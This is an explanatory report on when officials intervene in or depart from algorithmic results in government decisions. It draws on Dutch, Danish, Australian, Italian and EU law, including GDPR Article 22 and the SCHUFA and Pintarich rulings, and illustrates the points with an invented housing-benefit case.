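# Human intervention and deviation from algorithmic results in public administration

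## What do human intervention and deviation mean in an automated government decision?

Public bodies use computer systems to prepare or take decisions on benefits, taxes, permits, inspections and child protection. Some systems calculate an amount and send the letter. Others only point an inspector to a file that looks unusual. In either case, the citizen may want to know whether a person looked at the matter and could have decided otherwise.

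An administrative decision is a decision by a public body that fixes the rights or duties of a person or firm in a particular case. The algorithmic result is the score, classification, recommendation, calculation or draft decision that a system produces for that case. Human intervention is any act by which an official examines the result or the case behind it, before or after the decision. If the official then decides differently from the result, that is a deviation, which some studies call an override. An official who checks a refusal, finds it correct and signs it has intervened without deviating. Approving three hundred drafts in a morning without opening the files hardly counts as intervention. Meaningful human intervention therefore requires someone with the authority, knowledge, information and time to change the outcome. The law also sets its own tests for what counts as meaningful.

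It is hard to say how often officials intervene, even in a well-studied country like the Netherlands. In *Digitalisering* (2021), judges of the Council of State (Raad van State), the country's highest general administrative court, compared three attempts to map the algorithms in Dutch government and found that the results varied. The judges doubted the Court of Audit's finding that automatic decision-making occurred only in simple administrative acts with no impact on citizens. Dutch agencies impose traffic fines and award child benefit without an official looking at the case, and both affect what people owe or receive.

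In an invented case, a woman who rents a flat earned €32,000 last year from her warehouse job. In March her employer halves her hours, and in May she applies for housing benefit. The scheme is open to tenants whose current income is less than €26,000 a year, and hers is now about €16,000. But the housing office's system takes income from the latest tax record, which covers last year. It therefore uses the €32,000 figure and refuses her application, and the letter goes out the next day without any official having opened the file.

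### Where a person can act

Her refusal began years earlier, when the people who built the system had to turn "current income" into something a computer could look up. They chose the latest tax record, presumably because it is complete, verified and available for nearly everyone. As the Raad van State pointed out, agencies make important choices like this whenever they translate a statute into work processes and software. They make these choices after parliament has passed the law, and each one can decide the outcome for thousands of people at once. But nobody examines an individual case while making them, so designing the rules is not human intervention in the strict sense. The Dutch government's questionnaire for new systems, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (2026), makes a similar distinction. It asks why a public body wants an algorithm, what algorithm and data it will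 use, and how it will use the output, and it covers human intervention under the last question.

The next opening is the data. Public bodies copy much of what they know from one another's registers, so one wrong entry can spread through many decisions and leave the citizen to get it corrected at one office after another. In a 2018 advisory opinion published in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Council of State wanted public bodies to state in every decision which decision rules they had applied and which data they had taken from other bodies. That would help the tenant, because the letter would then mention last year's tax record. But the record correctly shows what she earned last year, so an accuracy check would find no error. Only someone who asks whether this is the right record for the question will see the problem.

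Risk selection is the use of an algorithm to choose which files an official will examine. According to a government answer to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, the Dutch data protection authority advised in October 2024 that public bodies may do this without a specific legal basis under certain conditions. They may use the selection only to judge whether action is needed, such as making enquiries, and consequences for the person may follow only after manual handling. In the NPD's *Bestuurlijke reactie op Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (2026), Dutch public service providers describe the technique as essential.

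Selection can also work in the citizen's favour. Guckelberger (2024) explains in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that German tax and social law allow a fully automated decision unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. Someone therefore has to find the files where such a reason exists. A housing office could, for example, send an official every application in which recent wages differ from the tax record by more than a quarter, which would have included the tenant's.

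Prior review is human examination of a case before the public body issues the decision. At the Finnish registration office PRH, where automation only assists, the information system prepares a draft, and the officer in charge verifies it, finalises it and makes the decision. Reviewing and signing are separate acts even when one person does both. Finnish law reflects this distinction. The conditions for automated decisions in Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (2023), an amendment to the Administrative Procedure Act, apply where no natural person checks and approves the outcome. A team leader who signs a list of refusals that nobody has read approves them without checking them. The Dutch municipality of Beuningen tries to prevent this through its AI policy, which requires officials to compare a system's output with the specific situation and forbids them to avoid responsibility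 by saying that the system leaves them no choice (Gemeente Beuningen, 2025).

Reconsideration is human re-examination of a decision that the public body has already issued, usually at the citizen's request. In the invented case, nobody reads the file before this stage, which happens only if the tenant objects. The stage seems important, given that people in the Netherlands lodge about 2.5 million objections a year against administrative decisions of all kinds, while the administrative courts handle about 100,000 cases, according to the Raad van State. The review of an objection can also be automated. Finnish Customs may let a system grant a request for review, but an official always issues any answer that goes against the customer.

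### Rules, models and the room the law leaves

How the system works partly determines what an official can usefully do at any of these points. A rule-based algorithm applies rules that people have written, often by translating legislation. Each rule has the basic form "if x, then y", such as "if income on the tax record is €26,000 or more, refuse". A complex system chains thousands of such rules, but each step can still be inspected. The tenant's caseworker can trace the refusal to a single comparison and see which income figure was used.

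A learned model derives its rules during training from data about earlier cases. Two Dutch ministries describe this in a consultation paper, Internetconsultatie's *Reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Algemene wet bestuursrecht*. Once trained, the model applies those rules to the data of a new case, much as a rule-based system would. Suppose the housing office trained a model on ten thousand old applications, each labelled by whether it later turned out to contain a mistake. For a new applicant, the model would estimate the probability of a mistake from patterns associated with past mistakes. The probability would not show what the mistake was, or whether there was one. A caseworker who receives a score of 0.8 often has no single step to trace and has to investigate the case itself.

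A second distinction is between bound powers and discretion. Under a bound power, the law fixes the outcome once the public body has established the facts. Discretion is the room the law leaves a public body to weigh interests or choose between lawful outcomes. The German federal rule, § 35a in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows full automation only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). A margin of assessment is room to judge whether the facts meet a condition for the decision, such as whether a person is "suitable", when reasonable officials could disagree. The German rule on broadcasting-fee notices, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, also excludes both discretion and a margin of assessment.

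The distinction between rule-based systems and learned models concerns how a system arrives at its result, while the distinction between bound and discretionary powers concerns what the law lets the public body do with that result. Rule-based systems often go with bound powers, and learned models with decisions that take judgement. Child benefit, for example, is a bound power, and a list of rules can calculate it. But a fixed calculation can also serve a discretionary decision. Before widening a road, Dutch authorities calculate the noise with a fixed model, and a person then weighs the project as a whole, with the noise as one consideration among several. A learned model can also be used for a question of fact, where there are no interests to weigh. In 2021 the Dutch immigration service was developing image recognition to estimate whether stamps and signatures on foreign birth and marriage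 certificates were genuine, work that its staff did by hand for some 50,000 documents a year.

Finnish practice shows why conditions on the legal power should be kept separate from conditions on the system. The transport agency Traficom applies both: it automates only duties that involve no case-by-case consideration, and its system follows processing rules laid down in advance. The Finnish Legal Register Centre (Oikeusrekisterikeskus) also automates tasks in which a human has already assessed whatever needed case-by-case consideration, as it explains in *Automated decision-making*. A decision that involves some discretion can therefore be completed automatically, provided that a person has already dealt with the discretionary part.

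The Dutch government argued in 2017 that human intervention in principle adds no value when a power is bound and the room for assessment is very small, and gave child benefit, traffic fines and changes in student finance as examples. According to the ministries' paper on Internetconsultatie, a fully automated decision under a bound power should come out exactly as it would if a person applied the rules. This seems right for a speeding fine with a clear photograph. But the argument depends on the programmers having translated the rule correctly and the system having the relevant facts. The tenant's case meets neither condition. Granting her benefit is a bound power, since anyone below the limit qualifies, and a person who applied the statute to her payslips would have granted it.

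### The Council of State's classification

Systems also differ in how directly they are connected to the decision. The Raad van State distinguishes algorithms that determine all or part of a decision's content without human intervention from three situations in which the connection is less direct. The judges drew this distinction because Dutch administrative courts can review decisions but cannot directly review the choice to use an algorithm, so they need to know how the algorithm affects the decision.

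| What the algorithm does | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Determines the content of the decision | No official in the individual case | Netherlands: student finance, child benefit, speeding fines from camera images |
| Supplies all the information needed for the decision | An official | Finland: draft decisions at PRH |
| Supplies information on one part of the decision | An official, who weighs it with other matters | Netherlands: noise calculations for a road project |
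| Finds patterns or makes predictions that may lead to an investigation | An official, if a decision follows at all | Netherlands: comparing water use with the addresses that welfare recipients have given |

The water-use project, an example of the last row, involves several steps between the meter reading and a decision about benefits. An unusual reading does not prove who lives in a home, but it may lead to enquiries. If these show that two people live together without having reported it, the municipality may cut or withdraw a benefit. An official can stop the process at each step. The refused tenant's case, by contrast, belongs in the top row because no official is involved between the tax record and the letter.

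The boundary between the top two rows is the least secure. If the housing office added a clerk at the end of its process, with a screen that showed "income €32,000, refuse" and a button to confirm, the system would move from the first row to the second, but the tenant would probably receive the same letter. People tend to follow an automated result despite evidence that it is wrong, which is known as automation bias. The paper on Internetconsultatie records the argument that a partly automated decision hardly differs from an ordinary one, since the human act is decisive. It also records the reply that citizens may then expect to learn how the official intervened and whether the interaction with the computer was meaningful. The reply seems stronger, because the classification records where a person stands in the process, and concluding that a human took the decision requires knowing what that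 person saw and did.

### Kinds of deviation

Officials who do not accept a result have several options. The closest thing to a legal list of them is in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its provision on human oversight, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14* (July 2026 version), requires providers to supply high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can decide not to use the system, can disregard, override or reverse its output, and can interrupt its operation. The list does not include correcting the input or waiting, which caseworkers also do when handling files.

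In the tenant's case, the obvious step is to correct a fact. The caseworker checks her payslips, replaces €32,000 with €16,000 and reruns the calculation, and the system now grants the benefit. The decision differs from the first result but matches the second, so an office that compares decisions only with the latest result will count no deviation, even though a person has turned a refusal into a grant.

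Changing the outcome without changing the facts is a more serious step. Suppose the statute had named last year's income. The record would then be correct, and the refusal would follow from the law. An official who still wanted to grant the benefit would need a legal ground, such as a hardship clause. Dutch law has a related power, the inherent power to deviate, which allows a public body to depart from its own policy rules in special circumstances. Pels Rijcken's *Maatwerk met de Awb* (2019), a law firm's report on tailoring decisions under the Dutch General Administrative Law Act (the Awb), lists this power among the options the Act already offers. The caseworker who corrects the tenant's income departs from the algorithmic result in order to follow the rule, which is easy to confuse with departing from the rule itself.

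Sometimes the official does not yet know which answer is right. For example, one payslip shows a fall in income, but it may reflect a week of unpaid leave. The official can then postpone the decision and ask the tenant or her employer for more information. This is not yet a deviation, because there is no decision to compare with the algorithm's result, but the official has kept that result from becoming the decision. The tenant's rent still falls due while she waits.

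The last kind concerns a group of cases. After the twentieth applicant with a recent loss of wages, a manager may conclude that the tax record is a poor guide for all of them, suspend the automatic refusal for that group and have officials handle these files by hand. A caseworker seldom has the authority to do this alone. Unlike individual corrections, a group-wide change reaches people who would never have objected, and the office must say who belongs to the group and why.

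### The principles of good administration

Whether an official should intervene, and whether a deviation is justified, depends largely on the principles of good administration, the legal standards for how public bodies decide. For decisions made with algorithms, the ministries' paper on Internetconsultatie treats care, reasons, equality and proportionality as the most important, and Pels Rijcken also lists duties to hear the citizen. Care means that a public body must gather the relevant facts and interests before it decides. Under the duty to give reasons, it must explain the decision with reasons that the citizen can know and that support the outcome. Equality requires it to treat like cases alike, and proportionality forbids it to burden a person out of proportion to the purpose of the decision. The right to be heard lets a person give her side before an adverse decision. For the tenant,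 this might have meant a single question about her current wage.

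## What do the principles of good administration ask of a decision made with an algorithm?

Which of these principles the tenant can invoke depends on who decides and under which law. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives every person the right to have their affairs handled impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time, as well as rights to be heard, to see their file and to receive reasons. But Article 41 binds only the EU's institutions and bodies, as Galetta and Hofmann explain in *Evolving AI-based Automation*. The EU's Court of Justice has recognised largely the same rights as general principles of EU law, which also bind member states when they apply EU law, for example when they collect customs duties. These EU principles normally do not cover a housing benefit created by national law.

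The tenant would therefore rely on national law. In the Netherlands, the Awb requires authorities to prepare decisions with care (Article 3:2), act proportionately (3:4) and give reasons (3:46). The Council of Europe, which also has members outside the EU, set out a model code in Recommendation CM/Rec(2007)7. The code covers equality, proportionality and the right to be heard, among other things, but the recommendation does not bind governments.

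Galetta and Hofmann argue that a public body is still bound by these principles when it changes its technology. They also say lawyers should judge the system and the individual decision separately. The housing office might be allowed to use last year's tax record for most applicants but still have decided this tenant's case unlawfully.

### Four Danish systems

Much of the writing on automation and good administration is theoretical, but Roehl and Crompvoets (2025), in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, studied how six Danish public bodies worked in four policy areas. Between October 2019 and December 2020 they gathered 60 interviews, 159 documents and 13 observations, some of which involved following a caseworker for a whole working day. They chose the areas to differ in how far people agreed about policy aims and about what works.

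| Policy area | Decisions a year (approx.) | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Illness benefits | 40,000 | Decides most cases and prepares the rest for officials |
| Return to work after long illness | 120,000 | Collects data and suggests steps; officials handle every case |
| Agricultural subsidies | 37,000 | Decides most cases, partly from satellite images |
| Property valuation for tax | 1,700,000 | Decides most cases by comparing each property with 15 nearby |

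In the three areas where decisions could be fully automated, systems issued 70 to 80 per cent of them without an official. The same kind of system supported a principle of good administration in one office and damaged it in another, depending on how people organised the work around it.

The study has limits. The first author found the public bodies through personal contacts, and a Danish public-sector IT company partly funded his research. The researchers also spoke only to people inside government and its IT organisations, so they could describe the letters citizens received but not whether citizens understood them. The study is still unusually good evidence of what the principles mean in practice for caseworkers.

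### Care

EU case law requires an authority to use due diligence and to consider all information that might affect the result. A computer can help because it can search many more registers than a caseworker, and much faster. Speed also matters in its own right. Advocate General Jacobs, an adviser to the Court of Justice, once wrote that "slow administration is bad administration".

Using more sources also creates more places where errors can occur. In the Danish illness-benefit system, reimbursement depends on the sick person's salary. The tax authority supplies the salary data with codes for the type of pay, and sometimes changes these codes without clear warning. The data are then wrong or missing, and a municipality may issue an incorrect decision even though nobody there has changed anything. Roehl and Crompvoets call such small upstream changes "petite decisions", and all four areas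 had trouble keeping track of them.

An official can question the choice of data, which is what the tenant needed, but can seldom repeat the whole search. Galetta and Hofmann doubt that officials would have time to go through every database by hand, and expect the effort to discourage them except in rare cases. A realistic form of care is probably to check the one or two facts on which the outcome depends, such as the tenant's current income.

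### Individual assessment and the rule against fettering

Some laws require a public body to consider a person's circumstances beyond what a form collects. Automation can help if it handles the routine cases and gives officials more time for the others. But officials can also become very good at operating the system while growing less familiar with the lives of the people in it. Roehl and Crompvoets saw this in three of the four areas. One caseworker who helped people return to work used to tell vulnerable clients beforehand what the automatic letters would mean, because she found the letters cold and rigid. She thought some colleagues did the same, but they did not really discuss it with their manager. Whether clients got this help therefore depended on which caseworker they had.

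In common-law countries such as England and Australia, a further rule protects individual assessment. A public body with discretion may adopt a policy on how to use it, but it may not "fetter" its discretion by applying the policy so rigidly that no one's circumstances could make a difference. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a well-known English case, the company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, and the ministry had a policy of refusing investment grants for items under £25. The House of Lords accepted the refusal, holding that a ministry may have such a policy if it is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

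The legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe, whom Roehl and Crompvoets cite, applies this to automation. If the law obliges a body to consider individual aspects, the body cannot leave the decision to a system that cannot depart from its guidelines. Adding an official does not always solve the problem. Suppose a licensing officer has discretion to refuse taxi licences, receives a risk score for each applicant and refuses everyone above 0.7. The threshold then works as a policy, although nobody has adopted it as one. It may even be worse than a written policy, because an applicant who does not know about the threshold cannot argue for an exception.

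A high rate of agreement with the score does not prove that the officer has fettered her discretion, since the score may usually be right. Stronger evidence would be that she did not know she could deviate, or never read what applicants sent in. Galetta and Hofmann compare such arrangements to a *trompe-l'œil*, a painting that creates an illusion of depth, because an official presses the final button but the automated steps before it are virtually impossible to double-check. The fettering rule would not help the tenant, though, because the decision on her benefit is a bound power, which leaves the official no discretion to fetter.

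### Does a decision need a mental process?

The fettering rule deals with officials who think too little about a case. The Federal Court of Australia had to decide in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) what legal effect a letter has when an authority sends it about a matter that nobody has decided.

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including some $335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. Mr Celantano, the official handling the request, discussed a lump-sum payment with Pintarich by telephone, and the two came away with different ideas of what it would cover. Celantano then typed some details into a template, and the system generated a letter and sent it before he had read it. The letter accepted $839,115.43, described as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Pintarich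 showed the letter to his bank, borrowed money and paid on time.

In May 2016 the tax office decided to waive only a small part of the interest. Pintarich replied that the office had already waived nearly all of it in the letter and could not decide the matter again. All three appeal judges agreed with him about the natural meaning of the letter, but two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, dismissed his appeal. They held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached no conclusion on the interest. He wrongly believed that he had no authority to waive so much, and he recorded in his notes that the office was still considering the request. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair and make official letters less reliable, but thought such situations unlikely to arise often.

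Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would regard the letter as a decision. He compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets back a different text and signs it unread. If an agency could disown a letter because its official had privately meant something else, nobody could safely rely on official letters. Kerr also found it artificial that the tax office stood by the payment arrangement in the letter while disowning the rest. He doubted that the problem was rare, since Australian departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions.

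The High Court refused to hear a further appeal. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, calls the refusal a missed opportunity. She cites a 2017 count of 29 legislative provisions, covering 11 federal agencies, that explicitly let computers make decisions on behalf of an official. The tax office later accepted that a waiver requires both a mental process and communication of the result, according to *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*, a note by the Australian law firm Sladen Legal.

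The rule that somebody must think about a case protected the agency here, although it sounds like a protection for citizens. The agency was not bound by a favourable letter because its own official had not checked it. Kerr's approach seems better suited to automated administration, because it holds an agency responsible for what it sends. Under this approach, the tax office could still have tried to undo the decision. Australian law sometimes allows a body to treat a seriously flawed decision as void and decide again, but the tax office chose not to argue this.

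The ruling also has limits. The majority accepted that its description of a decision might not fit every legal question, and it distinguished earlier cases about whether a person could seek review. Some statutes treat a computer's output as the agency's decision. So even though Pintarich lost, an Australian who received an automatic refusal like the tenant's might still have a decision to challenge.

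### The right to be heard

Public bodies that issue decisions in bulk often find hearings impractical. In *Kamino* (2014), a customs case, the Dutch government argued before the EU's Court of Justice that there were so many demands for payment that hearing everyone beforehand would be inefficient. The court held that the right to be heard still applied. But it added that a breach leads to annulment only if the outcome could have been different without it, a condition the tenant would easily meet.

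Automation can make hearings easier to organise. If a system drafts a decision in seconds, the office has time to send the draft to the citizen and ask what is wrong with it. Similarly, the Danish agricultural agency has a smartphone app that shows farmers a map of their fields in green, yellow or red, depending on whether the monitoring registers them as meeting the subsidy conditions. Farmers can send in further information to document what is growing there. In the property-tax system, owners can correct some of the data through an online portal before the valuation becomes final. By contrast, the two systems for illness and return to work offered people little more than a receipt.

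The difficulty arises when answers do not fit the form. A system that only has a field for annual income cannot process even a clear statement such as "My employer halved my hours in March." An official can read the sentence, see which legal condition it concerns and ask for a payslip. People also need to know which data to respond to, so Galetta and Hofmann argue that the right to see the file under Article 41 should cover the sources and specific data that an automated system used.

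### Reasons, and the Italian rulings

A public body can explain how its system works in general without explaining why one person lost her benefit. Since 2016, French law has entitled people to information about the criteria and weights in the algorithms used in decisions about them. Galetta and Hofmann do not find the early experience particularly promising, because knowing the details of a system may not help someone understand her own case. They want each decision to state what information the authority used, how the system processed it and how the output influenced the outcome.

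Standard texts made Danish decision letters more complete, at least formally, but farmers often received 10 to 15 pages of detailed text and maps. The property-tax agency had a harder task because each valuation draws on more than 100 data points. It used a machine-learning model that compares a home with 15 nearby properties, and the letter describes the most important differences. A head of department told Roehl and Crompvoets that more aggressive machine learning would have given higher quality, but the agency preferred a model it could explain.

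When a model is too complex to explain, another program can analyze its output and suggest a reason for it. Galetta and Hofmann warn that this reason may differ from what produced the result. An official who signs the suggested text may therefore misstate the reason for the result. She can find a reason of her own by investigating the case. For example, if a high risk score leads a caseworker to discover undeclared wages, the wages are the reason for the decision.

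In a 2022 case on airline passenger data, the EU's Court of Justice held that where legislation requires criteria to be fixed in advance, an authority may not use a self-learning system that changes them without human intervention or review. Galetta and Hofmann think the ruling excludes technology that gives people too little information to review what it has done, but does not ban machine learning itself.

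Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State (Consiglio di Stato), has developed similar requirements in disputes over assigning teachers to schools. In ruling 2270/2019, it required that the rule behind an algorithm be knowable, so that a court can judge whether the rule is logical and reasonable. Ruling 8472/2019 concerned a nationwide transfer procedure for which the education ministry had used an algorithm unknown to the teachers. Carloni, in *I principi della legalità algoritmica*, identifies the principles of transparency, non-exclusivity and non-discrimination in this case law.

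Non-exclusivity means that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person may not rest solely on an automated process. A human must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it. According to a summary on the professional news site AteneoWeb, non-discrimination requires the authority to use suitable mathematical or statistical procedures, correct the causes of inaccurate data and keep the risk of error low. Italy wrote principles of this kind into Article 30 of its public procurement code in 2023.

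The Italian judges made human involvement a safeguard for the citizen, while the Australian majority made it a condition for a decision to exist. The Italian principles also depend on one another. Non-exclusivity means little without knowability, because an official who does not know what a result is based on can hardly reject it for a good reason. Italian courts continue to receive such disputes, and in 2022 a regional court in Puglia dealt with a case about forestry grants whose applicants did not know how an algorithm had ranked them.

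### Equality, proportionality and the conflict between them

Consistency is one of the strongest arguments for automation. Fifty officials processing the same claims will apply the same rule in slightly different ways, whereas a rule-based algorithm applies it identically each time. Denmark introduced its new property valuations after a public scandal over large differences between nearly adjacent homes. Before a valuation becomes final, the new system compares it with others in the district, and officials may then reassess a single property or the whole group. This was the most thorough quality control in the Danish study, and it was expensive.

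But a system also makes its mistakes consistently. The tenant's housing office treats everyone alike by using last year's income, so it overstates the income of people who have just lost half their wages. Learned models can also carry past discrimination into new cases. Under EU law, even neutrally worded criteria may not put people with a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin or disability, at a particular disadvantage. Galetta and Hofmann conclude that public bodies must check for this and document the result.

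An official reviewing a single file can see how that applicant differs from the rest, but she is unlikely to notice that the system refuses twice as many applicants from one group as from another, because each refusal may look reasonable on its own. To detect that pattern, someone has to compare the figures across many cases.

Proportionality requires the authority to choose the measure that restricts a person least while still achieving its purpose. This means comparing the measure with alternatives, such as a smaller penalty or a warning. Lawmakers can make the comparison in the statute, or programmers can build it into the system. Galetta and Hofmann think that programming it would require extensive documentation of the data and the alternatives. A system can apply a sliding scale of penalties more evenly than people do, but it usually lacks information about the consequences, for example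 that a deduction of €200 a month will cause someone to lose her home.

Sometimes the problem lies in the system as a whole, and an official cannot resolve it by handling one case fairly. Roehl and Crompvoets, for example, ask whether it is proportionate to monitor every Danish farm by satellite to check subsidies.

An official who deviates from an algorithm's result to make a decision proportionate may end up treating people unequally. Suppose the housing office reclaims €1,200 from everyone who reported a pay rise too late, and the law allows it to reduce the amount in cases of hardship. A caseworker learns that one father is about to be evicted and lowers his debt to €300. Another tenant has the same debt and the same arrears, but the system processes her case and she pays in full. Each decision looks defensible on its own, but together they seem to treat similar tenants differently.

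Equality requires the office to give the other tenant the same relief or to point to a relevant difference between her and the father. The office need not charge him the €1,200 after all. If the threat of eviction was the reason for the deviation, it counts for her too. But the system may hold no data on rent arrears, in which case nobody knows that her case is similar. If the caseworker deviated only because she found the father more sympathetic, she had no proper reason to do so. She can test her reason by considering whether she would be willing to write it down as a rule for the next applicant. If the office forbade deviations to avoid this problem, it would treat unlike cases alike, and in a common-law country it would probably fetter its discretion.

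### Decisions that come from several systems

The classic principles assume that one authority decides a case and can answer for it. In Denmark, it was not always clear who was responsible even within a single authority. Managers often believed that the IT department was responsible for automated decisions, and Roehl and Crompvoets found no document that divided the task of oversight. Managers could see from the systems how many cases had been processed, but could learn much less about whether the outcomes were right. One head of department asked "Do you [actually] have to?" when wondering how to oversee decisions that a system makes alone.

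The principles of good administration become harder to meet when data pass through several organisations. Widlak, van Eck and Peeters (2021) propose principles of "good digital administration" centred on fairness, accountability and proportionality. As Roehl and Crompvoets describe their work, a public body remains responsible for its decisions and cannot hide behind "the computer says no". Roehl and Crompvoets also take from it the idea of automated network decisions, in which organisations feed one another data without an agreed process or shared definitions. "Income" may then mean taxable income at one office and wages at the next. Each office can follow its own rules correctly and the citizen can still get a wrong decision.

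Roehl and Crompvoets would like more attention to care, responsiveness and resilience, by which they mean the ability to notice and handle the effects of changes elsewhere. The Danish agricultural agency tried to achieve this by putting lawyers, caseworkers and IT staff in the same teams, where they wrote the legal guidance and configured the system together. It still struggled to foresee the effects of small changes.

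Officials can give early warning of such errors if they still have enough contact with citizens. Roehl and Crompvoets cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar of automated housing subsidies in the Netherlands, where these informal warnings had weakened. The officials had lost touch with the lives of the people they decided about, so they could not warn that the data might be poor.

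## When does the law require a human to take part?

In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Firms cannot rely on it, because the GDPR protects only natural persons. Police and prosecutors fall under a separate directive with a comparable rule.

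The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats Article 22 as a prohibition, although it reads like a right that someone has to claim. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved, the court held that an authority can breach Article 22 even if nobody has invoked it. The tenant's housing office therefore could not defend its automatic refusal by pointing out that she never asked for an official.

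### The elements of Article 22

The prohibition in Article 22 GDPR applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", but the CJEU and the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) both read the word broadly. According to the authority's *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual can count. An algorithmic result can therefore be a "decision" under Article 22 long before there is an administrative decision.

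Under joint guidelines from European data protection regulators, not every human act is enough to escape the prohibition on "solely" automated decisions. The person who intervenes must have the authority to change the decision, must consider all the relevant data and must do more than make a symbolic gesture. The Dutch authority adds that the official must know how the automated process works and how it influences the final decision, and must act after the system has produced its result but before the citizen feels the consequences.

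A legal effect is a change in someone's legal position. Fines, tax assessments and permits all have one, and so does the refusal of the tenant's benefit. It is harder to say when other effects are significant enough. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks that a request for more information or a routine check normally isn't, even if it takes the citizen some time. A greater chance that the authority will discover a mistake in an application isn't significant enough either. But an unannounced home visit based only on an automated selection may well be, as may sharing a risk label with other authorities or investigating someone year after year because of one old selection.

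The authority drew partly on 2023 rulings by the Amsterdam court of appeal about the taxi platforms Ola and Uber, whose automated decisions affected drivers' work and income. It concluded that a public body should ask whether this type of decision can significantly affect people. A body therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by showing that a particular result was favourable.

Article 22 allows fully automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorises them. Public bodies mostly rely on authorisation by law, and that law must also contain suitable safeguards. For contracts and consent, Article 22 lists the minimum safeguards as the rights to human intervention, to express one's view and to contest the decision. It lists no minimum for decisions authorised by law, but the CJEU held in SCHUFA that the safeguards must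 include at least the same three rights, along with measures against errors and discrimination.

Under the GDPR, if no exception applies, a human must intervene meaningfully before a decision takes effect. If the law authorises full automation, it may be enough that the citizen can get a human to look at the decision afterwards.

### When a score is the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from the agency. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some entries she considered wrong. The agency told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said its business partners made the actual decisions. When the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse declined to act, she went to the administrative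 court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

The SCHUFA case was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22 (*To Score Is to Decide*, Verfassungsblog, 2023). The court held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally lacked the information to do so.

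The Dutch government applies this reasoning to public bodies too. According to *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2025), a decision that depends mainly on an automated score is an automated decision even if a human formally takes it. If the licensing officer in the earlier example refuses every taxi driver with a risk score above 0.7, a court in the EU could find that the score was the decision and that the authority needed a law authorising it.

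The outcome is less clear if she investigates each applicant properly and still agrees with the score 98 per cent of the time. The CJEU relied on the German court's finding about how often banks refused loans, and did not examine what bank employees did with the scores or set a maximum rate of agreement. The Dutch authority looks at what the official knew and checked, which seems better for this case because a high rate of agreement proves little on its own. But a court that sees only the statistics may find it hard to distinguish her from a colleague who never opens a file, so she would need some record of her work.

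The ruling also concerned two separate organisations. A single authority that calculates the score and takes the decision can explain both, so the gap in protection that worried the CJEU is smaller. However, the broad meaning of "decision" does not depend on two organisations being involved.

### The Dutch exception

Article 40 of the Dutch GDPR implementing act exempts administrative bodies from the prohibition on fully automated decisions, unless the decision is based on profiling. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health, reliability or behaviour.

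The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens illustrates the difference with a system that selects everyone above a certain amount. The system is profiling if it selects them because people above that amount tend to pose a risk, but it is only applying the law to a fact if it selects them because the law sets a different rate above that amount. By this test, the housing office did not profile the tenant when it compared €32,000 with the limit of €26,000. If she lived in the Netherlands, Article 40 would seem to allow the automatic refusal.

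But the authority concluded that part of Article 40 is invalid under EU law. The GDPR requires the law to contain safeguards, whereas this part of the article leaves each public body to provide them, even though they are supposed to bind that body. In the authority's view, a fully automated decision is lawful only if other legislation protects the citizen well enough. The Awb can often do so if the public body builds the Act's requirements into the automated process.

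Under the Awb, a public body must normally hear an applicant before it refuses her on the basis of facts that she did not supply, such as last year's tax record. The Act makes an exception for financial decisions, but only if a successful objection can completely undo the harm. The authority infers that the system must recognise cases where the harm might not be completely undone and send them to an official. One example is a large, unexpected bill that someone can pay only by taking irreversible steps. Similarly, the housing office could pay the tenant her missed benefit later, but that would not help much if she had already lost her flat.

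The authority also expects manual handling when the public body may hold relevant information that its system cannot take into account. If the tenant had attached a recent payslip to her application, an official would have had to look at it. Dutch law may therefore require a human in some cases even when the power is bound and nobody has been profiled.

### Risk selection and the five conditions

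The authority wrote its advice because the state secretary for taxation had asked whether the automated selection of tax returns needed new legislation. It answered that public bodies may use risk selection without a specific legal basis if they meet five conditions:

1. They have investigated the risk of discrimination beforehand and dealt with it.
2. They check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
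3. Being selected has consequences for a person only after meaningful human intervention.
4. The selection has no other significant effects automatically, for instance because the body stores the risk label or shares it for other uses.
5. The person can learn enough about the selection.

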